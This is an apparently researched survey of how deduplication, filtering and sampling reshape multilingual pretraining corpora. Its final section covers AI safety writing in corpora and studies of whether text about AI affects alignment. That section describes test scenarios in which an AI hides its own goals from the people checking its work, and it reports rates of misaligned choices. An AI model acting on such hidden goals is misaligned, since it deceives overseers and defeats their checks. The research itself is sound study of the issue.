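A model can also recall in one language what it learned in another. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on excerpts from 20 English books and their translations. It used existing translations into Vietnamese, Spanish and Turkish, and new ones made for the study in six languages with little text, including Yoruba and Tahitian. From excerpts in the new translations, which could not have been in its training data, GPT-4o identified the book's title and author 69% of the time. It filled in a missing character's name only about 6% of the time. These results show recall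 of content rather than wording, so they do not contradict the finding that paraphrases add little to word-for-word memory. However, removing a text from the Yoruba part of a corpus would not stop a model from recognising it in Yoruba if the English original remained.

The available results therefore do not support a general claim that models memorize low-resource languages more. A fair test would compare passages with the same number of exact and altered copies and require the model to reproduce the same amount of content in every language. It would also need to include languages such as Fon or Lombard, where most of the usable text comes from a few religious sites or Wikipedia templates.

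## How deduplication and quality filtering change each language's share and quality

Cleaning rarely removes the same proportion of text in every language, so it changes the balance of a multilingual corpus. The proportion of text that a step leaves in place is its retention rate, and the new balance follows from a short formula:

new share = old share × retention rate / sum of (old share × retention rate) over all languages

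Here it is for a corpus with three languages:

| Language | Share before | Retention rate | Share × rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36.0 | 88.5% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 4.5 | 11.1% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The products add up to 40.7, so the whole corpus keeps 40.7% of its text, and a language gains share only if it keeps more than that. Language A loses 60% of its text, but its share hardly changes because it makes up most of the corpus and so largely determines the average. Language C's share falls by half, which may be harmless. If four-fifths of the text labelled C was really in language A, the filter has corrected C's share, but the formula would give the same result if the filter had removed good text.

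Retention rates multiply from one step to the next. If deduplication keeps 50% of a language's text and a filter then keeps 40% of what remains, 20% of the original text is left, which is the figure for C.

### Sampling weights and repeated passes

Developers often change the languages' raw shares when they sample training data. A common method, temperature sampling, raises each share to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to total 100%. With τ = 1 the shares stay the same, and higher values make them more equal. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) used τ = 3.3. The next table applies that value to the cleaned corpus, assuming it had 1 trillion tokens before cleaning and the developer trains on 100 billion.

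| Language | Tokens after cleaning | Share of training mix | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 billion | 57.5% | 0.16 |
| B | 45 billion | 30.6% | 0.68 |
| C | 2 billion | 11.9% | 6.0 |

Language C now makes up almost 12% of the training text, but only because training passes over the same 2 billion tokens six times. Without the cleaning, C would have had 10 billion tokens and made up 14.6% of the mix, with about 1.5 passes over its text. Sampling can protect a small language's share from a strict filter, but it does so by repeating the remaining text more often.

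Copies that escape deduplication do the most damage in the languages whose data developers repeat most. If 20 copies of a page remain and the model makes five passes over the data, it trains on the same text 100 times, which makes memorization much more likely. In language A, it would train on those 20 copies only about three times in total.

### Deduplicating one snapshot at a time

The FineWeb team first tried removing near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots, from newest to oldest. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, this cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The team then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens. Models trained on the deduplicated text scored little better than those trained on the text with duplicates, and far below a model trained on RefinedWeb.

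To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from late 2013. It trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, which it first deduplicated within the snapshot to 171 billion tokens. The removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. The crawler captures them again in later years, so deduplication deletes the 2013 copies, while junk that soon vanished has no later copy to match. The share formula also applies to good and bad pages, and it shows that deduplication can lower a snapshot's quality even though it ignores quality. In an invented example, 20% of a snapshot is junk, and deduplication keeps 30% of the junk but only 5% of the good pages. Junk then makes up 60% of what remains.

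Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. The FineWeb team suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies in clusters of hundreds of thousands, and that removing them from clusters of fewer than about 100 can hurt performance.

The 2013 experiment is weaker evidence against comparing all snapshots than it first appears, because newer copies of the good pages were still in the corpus, but with a different weight. Deduplicating each snapshot separately can leave dozens of copies of a page that stayed online for ten years, but only one copy of a page that lasted a month. The method therefore unintentionally gives long-lived pages extra weight.

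The user underspirit hashed every text in FineWeb-Edu and found that 75% were exact copies, according to *Most of the data is duplicated?*, a thread on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Another user counted 324 million different texts among 1.28 billion documents, or about four copies of each. In Tencent's experiments, removing near-duplicates from the whole of FineWeb-Edu hardly changed the average score, so the extra copies seem to have had little effect on it, though they still raise the risk that a model will memorize the text.

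The choice of which copy to keep also affects the age of a corpus. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that keeps only the most recently crawled copy of each page. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 remained, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020. Most of the remaining text from older crawls therefore later disappeared or changed, and FineWeb's result is a good reason to check that text's quality separately.

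Some developers do not deduplicate small languages. *CulturaX* (2023) reports removing near-duplicates only in languages that still had more than 100,000 documents after cleaning, which was about half of the 167, and says this was done to promote the smaller languages. If deduplication halves the text in the large languages and leaves a small one alone, the small language's share almost doubles, although no pages have been added. Sampling weights could produce the same share from deduplicated text, and the developer could then choose which pages to repeat.

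### Deduplication in nine languages

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues went back to deduplicating across all snapshots, one language at a time. To measure the effect, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Each was trained on 350 billion tokens of one language, taken either before or after deduplication. They tested the models on 84 benchmarks, chosen from 197 because scores rose steadily during training and varied little between runs.

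Scores generally improved, but the gains varied widely, and some languages gained little or nothing. The team saw no link between a language's gain and how much text was available in it. Nine languages are too few to rule out a link, especially since only Swahili and Telugu counted as low-resource.

The results are also harder to interpret for a small language. Deduplication leaves less text, so training takes more passes over it to reach the same 350 billion tokens, which brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

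### Why rules for English fail elsewhere

Rule filters measure simple properties of a page and reject it if a value is too high or too low. One widely used set of rules comes from Gopher, an early Google DeepMind language model. It rejects pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and pages where more than 90% of the lines start with a bullet point. Like jusText, it also counts function words, such as "the" or "with", and it rejects pages with fewer than two.

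Several such rules depend on English. One C4 rule deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. When the FineWeb team applied C4's rules one at a time to English pages, this rule removed about 30% of the tokens and gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The remaining C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so even in English the punctuation rule removed a lot of text for the improvement it gave.

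A rule that requires punctuation at the ends of lines would delete most good writing in Thai, where a space often marks the end of a sentence. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) accepts Arabic pages that have no punctuation at the ends of lines, because informal Arabic on the web often has none. Limits on average word length cause a similar problem, since Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more.

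Penedo and colleagues tested several ways to set limits automatically. These three worked best:

- Fixed tail: choose the limit that would reject 10% of a reference text, such as the language's Wikipedia.
- Equal proportion: find what proportion of English reference text the English limit rejects, then choose the limit that rejects the same proportion in the other language.
- Equal distance: if the English limit is two standard deviations above the English average, put the new limit two standard deviations above the other language's average.

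They divided the rules into three groups and trained a model in each of the nine languages for every workable combination of method and group. In total, they trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each. The table shows average ranks among the seven or eight versions tested for each group, where 1 is best.

| Group of rules | No filter | English limits | Best method | Text removed by best method |
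|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length | 7.00 | unusable | 3.00 (fixed tail, Wikipedia) | 40% |
| Word length and non-alphabetic words | 6.33 | unusable | 3.22 (equal proportion, Wikipedia) | 47% |
| Repeated lines and phrases | 6.22 | 4.22 | 2.22 (equal distance, web text) | 26% |

"Unusable" means that the limits either removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language with a single rule or removed nothing. English limits were usable only for repetition, which depends less on how a language is written. Even for repetition, adapted limits ranked better while removing almost the same amount of text, so the improvement came from which pages they removed.

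Filtering with the adapted rules improved the models in all nine languages. Penedo and colleagues then tested the complete method on German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, which they had not used to design it. FineWeb2 beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages. In some languages, though, a corpus that specialists had built for that language alone was better than FineWeb2.

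None of the five extra languages is small, so the tests don't show how well the method works where the reference text is poor. If a bot wrote most of a language's Wikipedia from a template, a limit that accepts 90% of that Wikipedia would fit the template and could reject an ordinary story or forum post.

### Trained quality classifiers

A classifier can learn from examples what developers want instead of applying fixed rules. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built such filters on top of FineWeb2. The best one works like this:

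1. For each language, collect up to 80,000 good examples from each of several sources. These include exam questions, conversations with AI assistants, and instructions with answers.
2. Take 80,000 random FineWeb2 documents as examples of ordinary text.
3. Turn the first 512 tokens of each document into an embedding with XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.
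5. Score every document in the corpus and keep the highest scorers.

The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 119 billion tokens. It kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because a stricter filter would have left too little text in those two languages. The filter improved average performance, mostly in the larger languages. Filtering with a fastText classifier, which needs less compute, also gave better results than using unfiltered text, but filtering only by similarity to the good examples gave mixed results.

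In the best-known result, a model trained on filtered text matched the baseline's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with as little as 15% of the training tokens (about 18 billion instead of 119 billion). The 15% refers to how long the model trained, not how much of the corpus the filter kept.

This result is also weaker than it sounds, because the baseline scored barely above chance. On the French version of MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, the baseline scored 27.1% and the filtered model 29.0% at the end of training. The filter's examples of good text also included translated MMLU questions. The language models did not train on those questions, and Messmer and colleagues report that the improvement remained after they removed text overlapping with the benchmarks. But a filter that selects pages resembling exam questions should help most on exams.

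Some evidence suggests that the filter narrows the corpus. Training on filtered French text raised seven of nine benchmark scores but lowered the score on Mintaka, a set of factual questions, from 7.1% to 4.4%. A model trained on all five languages showed a similar but smaller drop. Mintaka scores are noisy, but the French drop is between two and three times the usual variation in one score, judging by the differences between runs that Penedo and colleagues measured in French. This is enough to suspect, but not to establish, that the filter discarded pages with useful facts. One version of the filter also favoured short documents, and any filter of this kind could discard specialist writing that looks nothing like its examples.

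Keeping a different fraction of each language's documents also changes the language balance. If a developer keeps 65% of the Danish documents and 10% of the German ones, Danish grows 6.5 times relative to German. The published corpus, FineWeb2-HQ, avoids this by keeping 10% of the documents in each of its 20 languages, but the main experiments tested only much looser filters for Danish and Arabic. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly after that, so the method currently does not help the languages with the least text.

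### Copies as a sign of quality

Deduplication shows how many copies each document had, but developers usually discard this number. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues saved it and compared it with the results of their filters. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, and the smallest share of those with a moderate number. Plotted against the number of copies, the rejection rate formed the same U shape in most of the other languages they checked, although its position depended on the size of the corpus.

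This makes sense if people republish good articles but have little reason to copy bad ones, while software copies advertisements and templates without limit. It also fits the theory that the pages FineWeb kept from 2013 were poor because no later pages matched them.

Rehydration uses this pattern to decide how often to repeat each document. The group of documents with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, so each appears ten times. Groups that the filters rejected more often than average get a weight of 1. The team interpolated between these two values for the rest. If the interpolation is linear, the formula is:

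weight = 1 + 9 × (overall rejection rate − group's rate) / (overall rejection rate − lowest rate)

For example, suppose the filters reject 40% of all documents, 25% of those in the best group and 30% of those with five copies. A document with five copies then appears seven times.

An earlier scheme, for the English corpus TxT360, repeated documents more often the more copies they had, from three times for 2–5 copies to ten times for more than 1,000. Penedo and colleagues object that the most copied pages are generally among the worst, and that fixed numbers do not transfer to small languages, where clusters of duplicates are smaller.

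Rehydration generally improved scores, even in languages where deduplication had brought little benefit. The team also trained models on documents with different numbers of copies, and the results agreed closely with the rejection rates, so the gains are unlikely to merely reflect the filters' preferences. However, the scores do not measure memorization, and training for five passes over the corpus exposes a model to a document with a weight of 10 fifty times. Rehydration also changes the language balance in a multilingual mix, because it acts as a retention rate above 100%.

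### Pages found in several corpora

Alrashed and Orabona's method, MixMinMatch, counts how many corpora contain a document rather than how many copies of it exist. It combines existing corpora in one language, removes near-duplicates with MinHash and keeps only documents that were in at least two of the corpora. The idea is that each corpus has its own filters, so a page that passed several sets of filters is probably good. Repeating a template 100,000 times does little to get it kept, because each corpus counts only once. Checking how many corpora contained a document adds almost no computation, since anyone who combines corpora has to deduplicate them anyway.

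Tests of the method covered Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, using the same model size as FineWeb2 and 29 billion training tokens. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The amount of available text is in brackets. The last column leaves out pages that qualified only because they were in the best existing corpus.

| Language | Best existing corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Pages in two or more | Pages in two or more others |
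|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 (41 billion) | 0.153 (178 billion) | 0.161 (54 billion) | 0.152 |
| Hindi | 0.080 (29 billion) | 0.089 (76 billion) | 0.087 (27 billion) | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 (79 billion) | 0.203 (168 billion) | 0.204 (56 billion) | 0.203 |

The matched pages beat the best existing corpus in all three languages. But comparing them with all pages, which isolates the effect of agreement, gave mixed results. Agreement helped in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish and did slightly worse in Hindi. In Turkish and Hindi, combining and cleaning the corpora seems to have produced nearly all of the gain. This is useful because the full combination has two to four times as much text as the best single corpus.

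The corpora are also less independent than the idea requires. Most of them come from Common Crawl, so they draw on much the same pages. CulturaX was built from mC4 and OSCAR, and mC4 is also one of the corpora used for matching. About 9 billion of the 54 billion matched Arabic tokens seem to qualify only because both mC4 and CulturaX contained them. For those pages, appearing in CulturaX as well as mC4 shows only that they passed CulturaX's extra cleaning.

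A page that appears in only one corpus may still be good. ArabicWeb24, the best existing Arabic corpus, kept 94% of its documents when Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates across all the sources, so few of its pages had copies elsewhere. When they removed its unique pages from the full Arabic combination, the score fell from 0.153 to 0.144. They conclude that appearing in several corpora is sufficient evidence of a page's quality but not necessary, and suggest giving better corpora more votes.

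The matched Arabic pages also did better than FineWeb2-HQ, even though matching takes very little compute and FineWeb2-HQ was filtered with a trained classifier. But the comparison may have been unfair, because FineWeb2-HQ has only 5.6 million Arabic documents. If these are about as long as the matched ones, they contain around 6 billion tokens, and a model would have to repeat them almost five times to train on 29 billion.

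For the smallest languages, agreement between corpora is likely to be a poor guide to quality. When most of the available text comes from Wikipedia and the Bible, the pages that several corpora share will come from those sources too. Corpora whose language classifiers make the same mistakes will also share mislabelled pages.

### Copying a small corpus on purpose

In *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately duplicated a whole corpus of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language with about 1.65 million speakers in Mexico. The corpus has only 6.6 million words in around 25 varieties, and they made versions with up to 30 identical copies of it.

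The researchers trained static word embeddings because they considered the corpus too small for a language model. Static embeddings are an older method that gives each word or fragment a single list of numbers whatever its context. To test them, the researchers used the embeddings to rank five other sentences by their similarity to each of 30 Nahuatl sentences. They compared these rankings with those of native speakers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. This τ is unrelated to the one in temperature sampling. The table shows the average of five runs for the better version of each method.

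| Method | Original corpus | Best result | Copies at best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.459 | 0.495 | 10 |
| Word2Vec | 0.357 | 0.483 | 22 |
| GloVe | 0.209 | 0.216 | 6 |

Each of the 30 rankings orders five sentences, which form ten pairs, so there are 300 pairs in total. If there were no ties, FastText's improvement means it put about five more pairs in the right order, and Word2Vec's means about 19 more. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues also used the same test to choose the best number of copies, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new sentences.

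Training on ten identical copies of a corpus is almost the same as making ten times as many passes over it. The embeddings may have improved only because they had not trained long enough on the original, and a comparison with longer training would settle this. Copying everything equally also leaves the balance within the corpus unchanged, so the study does not conflict with the case for deduplication, which is about pages that recur far more often than others.

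The study also found that using a carefully collected corpus improved scores much more than duplicating it, which may be a more useful result for a small language. Ready-made FastText embeddings from Common Crawl and from the Nahuatl Wikipedia scored only about 0.24, while those from the team's own corpus scored 0.459 before any duplication.

### Mixing 25 to 400 languages

Developers have long worried that a model gets worse at each language as they add more languages, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the text. The rest came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in FineWeb2, either in their natural proportions or with temperature sampling.

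| Languages besides English | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | English benchmarks, natural | English benchmarks, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

When languages were sampled in their natural proportions, increasing their number from 25 to 400 had almost no effect on English, and the average loss in the other large languages was stable. With temperature sampling, the loss in those languages rose by up to about 0.1.

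The stability under natural proportions is expected, because the added languages had very little data. FineWeb2 has 5 billion documents, and only 203 of its languages have at least 10,000 documents each. If documents are about equally long, each language below that threshold supplied fewer than about 120,000 of the 60 billion non-English tokens. The experiment shows that including such languages does not harm the others, but a model can learn very little of a language from so few tokens.

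Foroutan and colleagues attribute the losses under temperature sampling mainly to noisy text in small languages, which the sampling repeats more often. Audits of such corpora make this plausible, but temperature sampling also takes text away from the larger languages. The losses were smaller when the team kept the amount of text in those larger languages constant while adding new languages. The experiment does not separate the effect of noise from that of repetition, which could do harm even if the text were clean.

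The seven-point gap between the two English benchmark columns is puzzling. The team suggests that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under natural proportions. But with 25 languages, the two models predict English text almost equally well, so better general knowledge of English cannot easily explain the gap.

A second experiment, with 30 languages from mC4 and models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, varied the share of English. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the smaller model's loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English reached 40% of the mix, then rose. When the team instead kept 90 billion tokens in other languages and added English, English could make up 60% of the mix without hurting performance in the others. This suggests that performance in a language depends more on its number of tokens than on its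 share of the mix. Adding English to a fixed amount of Danish lowers Danish's share but may not make the model worse at Danish. A filter that removes most of the Danish text could make the model worse at Danish even if the language's share stayed the same.

Text quality may also determine whether training on several languages together helps or hurts performance in each one. Messmer and colleagues trained models on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish together, with as much text in each language as their single-language models had. The combined model's average rank in French was slightly better than the French-only model's with filtered text and slightly worse with unfiltered text. The pattern was the same in every language except Chinese, but the French differences were small.

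## AI safety writing in web corpora

Copying and filtering also change how much of a corpus deals with a given subject. AI safety writing covers the risks of AI systems and the problem of making them do what people intend, known as alignment. The literature is small, and much of it appears on a few websites that share posts. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety text in a web corpus, by language, before and after filtering.

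The closest public figures are for websites. In 2023 the Washington Post released a tool that shows how much of C4 came from each site. Willison used it in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* and found that simonwillison.net contributed 189,767 tokens, about 0.0001% of the corpus, and ranked 106,649th. A similar figure for LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, would include posts on other subjects and miss safety research on other sites.

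### One post on three sites

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. The team announced its first results in a LessWrong post in December 2025. The same post is on the Alignment Forum, an alignment research site that shares posts with LessWrong but shows fewer of the comments, and on GreaterWrong, a mirror that displays LessWrong's posts and comments with different menus. GreaterWrong also has a copy of a LessWrong topic page, itself titled *Alignment Pretraining*, which lists the post as a nine-minute read with 25 comments.

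Suppose a post has 2,000 words, and LessWrong and GreaterWrong both show 1,500 words of comments, while the Alignment Forum shows 300 words of those comments. Each site also has its own 50-word menu, which extraction fails to remove. If we ignore the few sequences that span two parts of a page, the LessWrong and GreaterWrong pages contain 3,600 different five-word sequences between them and share 3,500, a similarity of 0.97. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum pages also contain 3,600 between them but share 2,300, a similarity of 0.64.

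The table shows the similarity and the chance of a match with FineWeb's MinHash settings, for these invented lengths and three variations.

| Comments in the extracted text | LessWrong and GreaterWrong | LessWrong and Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.97, over 99.9% | 0.64, 33% |
| None on any site | 0.95, over 99.9% | 0.95, over 99.9% |
| 10,000 words on LessWrong and GreaterWrong | 0.99, over 99.9% | 0.19, under 0.1% |
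| None on GreaterWrong, because the crawler came early | 0.56, 12% | 0.64, 33% |

Posts with the most discussion are the most likely to stay in the corpus twice. If all three pages do match, FineWeb keeps one at random, so there is a two-in-three chance that it isn't the LessWrong copy.

New comments can also temporarily raise a post's share of the corpus during deduplication. If the crawler captures a post nine times, with a new comment each time, all nine captures survive exact deduplication. Only 22% of CuraWeb's documents survived that step, so the post's share would grow about 4.5 times, until MinHash removed most of the extra captures.

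Formatting can hide copies too. GreaterWrong's topic page has invisible soft hyphens in its titles, which mark where a browser may break a long word. To a program, "Discourse" with a soft hyphen is a different word. If words are separated at spaces, the post's title has seven words and three five-word sequences, all of which include "Discourse". None would match the title on LessWrong unless the program removed the soft hyphens first. This matters most for pages that consist mainly of titles.

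The machine learning conference ICML also has a page with the abstract of *Alignment Pretraining*, in which the last recommendation is worded differently. A search for repeated passages could link this page to the full paper, but MinHash would not. *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains posts collected in bulk through LessWrong's API. Developers who add such a dataset to a web crawl add another copy of each post.

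### Whether a removal request reaches the copies

A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file applies only to that site's own address. If LessWrong blocked a crawler, the crawler could still fetch the posts from GreaterWrong. A request to delete particular web addresses from an archive also misses the copies unless it lists their addresses. A mirror may drop a post soon after the original site does, but this does not remove it from old crawls or from datasets already downloaded.

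Copies of a page can miss later corrections. The Alignment Forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* still contains an early claim that further training on harmless tasks largely undoes the gains from safety training. The team later repeated the test with more data, got a negative result and added a note saying so. A copy crawled before the note was added contains only the original claim.

An author who wants to keep a post out of training data could put a marker in it. If the marker is in the page's HTML, a mirror may not copy it, and text extraction normally removes it. A unique string in the post's text is more likely to survive, because a site that copies the whole text also copies the string. Developers can search for the string and discard every page that contains it, at any address.

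Deduplication can remove the marker and leave the post. If thousands of posts use the same string, it looks like boilerplate, and a program that deletes repeated passages may delete it. Developers therefore need to check for markers before deduplication. They also can't use a marker to find an excerpt that omits it, such as an abstract.

### How filters treat specialist writing

CuraWeb provides the clearest evidence that standard filters remove technical text. Li and colleagues tested each of the usual rules on sample pages, using a model's labels and manual checks, then dropped five rules and loosened three. The table shows some of the changes.

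| Reason to reject a page | Usual limit | CuraWeb's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Few words | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Many symbols per word | above 0.1 | above 0.38 |
| Low share of alphabetic characters | below 0.8 | below 0.26 |
| Great length | 10,000 or more | none |
| Mostly bullet points | 90% or more | none |

The limit on alphabetic characters is meant to catch garbled text, but it also rejects pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules and go to the quality model.

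The new rules kept 87.3% of the documents, compared with 32.6% for the standard set. Li and colleagues take this as proof that standard rules discard too much useful text, but the new rules could also be letting junk through. Results from the quality model, applied next, are better evidence. The model accepted 23.2 billion documents. The standard rules would have passed only 12.7 billion to it, so they reject at least 10.5 billion documents that the model accepted.

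These figures cover all subjects, and the paper has no separate results for AI safety. The old length limit could have affected AI safety writing, where long essays are common. GreaterWrong's topic page lists one essay on alignment as a 68-minute read, which is about 17,000 words at 250 words a minute. That is over the limit whether the rule counts words or characters.

CuraWeb's quality model scores each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a low score on any one of these is enough for removal. Even a careful essay on how an AI system might deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon could be removed for a low safety score. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happens. CuraWeb is also an English corpus, so it provides no evidence about safety writing in other languages.

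Developers could lose a small literature from their training data without noticing, because general benchmarks test little of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately filtered one specialist subject out of the training data. The resulting models lacked that knowledge, but the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

### Training models on different text about AI

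Losing AI safety writing from the training data could make a model less useful to people who work on the subject. But some researchers think that keeping it also carries a risk. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people may learn to expect AI assistants to deceive people, and then do so itself when it acts as an assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

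To test the idea, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of English web text from DCLM. They then trained them on another 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. They compared four versions:

- unfiltered: ordinary web text
- filtered: the same text with most of the material about AI removed
- misaligned stories added: unfiltered text plus documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action
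- aligned stories added: unfiltered text plus documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well

Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. Some were fiction, and others imitated news articles, lectures or research papers. The team based the documents on a set of questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

The filter removed any page that mentioned a listed term, such as OpenAI, the fictional computer Skynet or the word "transformer". It also removed pages that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues designed the list to miss as little as possible, even if it removed unrelated pages. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but this is not an estimate of the amount of AI safety writing, because a chatbot tutorial, a film review and perhaps even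 a page about electrical transformers would count towards it.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI system designing its successor can build in its developers' goals, or build in its own and hide this from the people checking its work. The team based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts, and the added documents described situations similar to the ones in these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

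The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Post-training teaches a model to answer as an assistant. The team used 2.15 million conversations for this, then pairs of better and worse answers. For the last two columns, the team told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
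|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned stories added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned stories added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Before post-training, the results on article questions fit the hypothesis. Filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, misaligned stories raised them to 51%, and aligned stories cut them to 9%. On the held-out questions, filtering and aligned stories helped just as clearly, but misaligned stories made no difference.

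Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. Always choosing the first option would also give 50%, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so some of its gap to the filtered model may come from how it handled the format. The format explains much less of the result for aligned stories, since a score of 9% requires consistently preferring the aligned option.

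### The result that runs against the hypothesis

After post-training, the model that had trained on misaligned stories throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model (21% compared with 34%) and also did better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

The timing of the stories also mattered. When the team added misaligned stories only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned option 67% of the time before post-training and 42% afterwards. When it added them in a short extra stage at the end, the figures were 74% and 43%. These models used about a tenth as much added text as the model trained on misaligned stories from the start, yet they ended up worse than the unfiltered model. The team has no clear explanation for this. It trained each version only once, so some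 of the differences may be due to chance.

Removing text about AI helped little more once a model's training data included aligned stories. After post-training, the rate was 7% with both filtering and aligned stories, and 9% with aligned stories alone. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, with the average score on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to 48%. Adding aligned stories throughout lowered it to 45%.

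The documents Tice and colleagues added were new texts, and their filter removed AI news and science fiction along with safety writing. They did not test mirrored copies, so their results cannot show whether an extra copy of a LessWrong post does any harm.

Mirrors would also add much less text than the experiment did. Tice and colleagues used the LessWrong-43k dataset in building their filter. If it has 43,000 posts averaging 3,000 tokens, two extra copies of every post would add 258 million tokens. That is about a twentieth of the 5 billion tokens of stories the team added in pretraining, and many of the posts do not describe misaligned AI.

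### Objections and replies

Choosing between two written options is very different from what an AI agent does in a real task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their models were too small for realistic tests with tools and long documents. They have some evidence that the questions measure something real. When they trained the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which is known to cause bad behaviour on other subjects, the models chose many more misaligned options. Aligned stories did not protect the models against this kind of training.

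The added documents may also have worked mainly because they resembled the test. The held-out questions only partly rule this out, since the same language model wrote them in the same format. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with good AI characters in everyday settings, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. It had much less effect than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test. They acknowledge that resemblance to the test may be the main reason for their result, though the stories also contained a lot of plot and scenery, which may have weakened their effect.

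A third objection is that modern-scale post-training would overwhelm any effect of pretraining text. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either all aligned or all misaligned. They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training.

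On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. On tests that used realistic conversations, both usually did as well as or better than a model with neither. Averaged over tests of agents, the three models did not differ significantly. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model with misaligned documents did better than the one with aligned documents.

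OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of behaviour may make the whole subject more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. This would also fit the unexpected result Tice and colleagues found after post-training. OpenAI's experiment used only 340 million tokens of these documents, added them after pretraining and tested one kind of document, so it does not rule out an effect from more or better text.

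There is evidence that other documents can have a lasting influence on a model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, trained models on documents about a specification for the model's behaviour. Two models given the same further training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had described.

Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, raises a different concern. A highly capable model might recognise aligned stories as artificial because nothing else in its training data refers to them, and then learn to distrust developers who had tried to shape its view of the world. One reply to the post cites research in which the apparent reliability of a document's source had little effect on what models learned from it. Developers could also label the stories as artificial. Another reply is that a model is unlikely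 to notice such things during pretraining. Variengien answers that the cited research used around 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' collection, but also calls the concern speculative, and nobody in the discussion points to a test of it.

### What Anthropic said in May 2026

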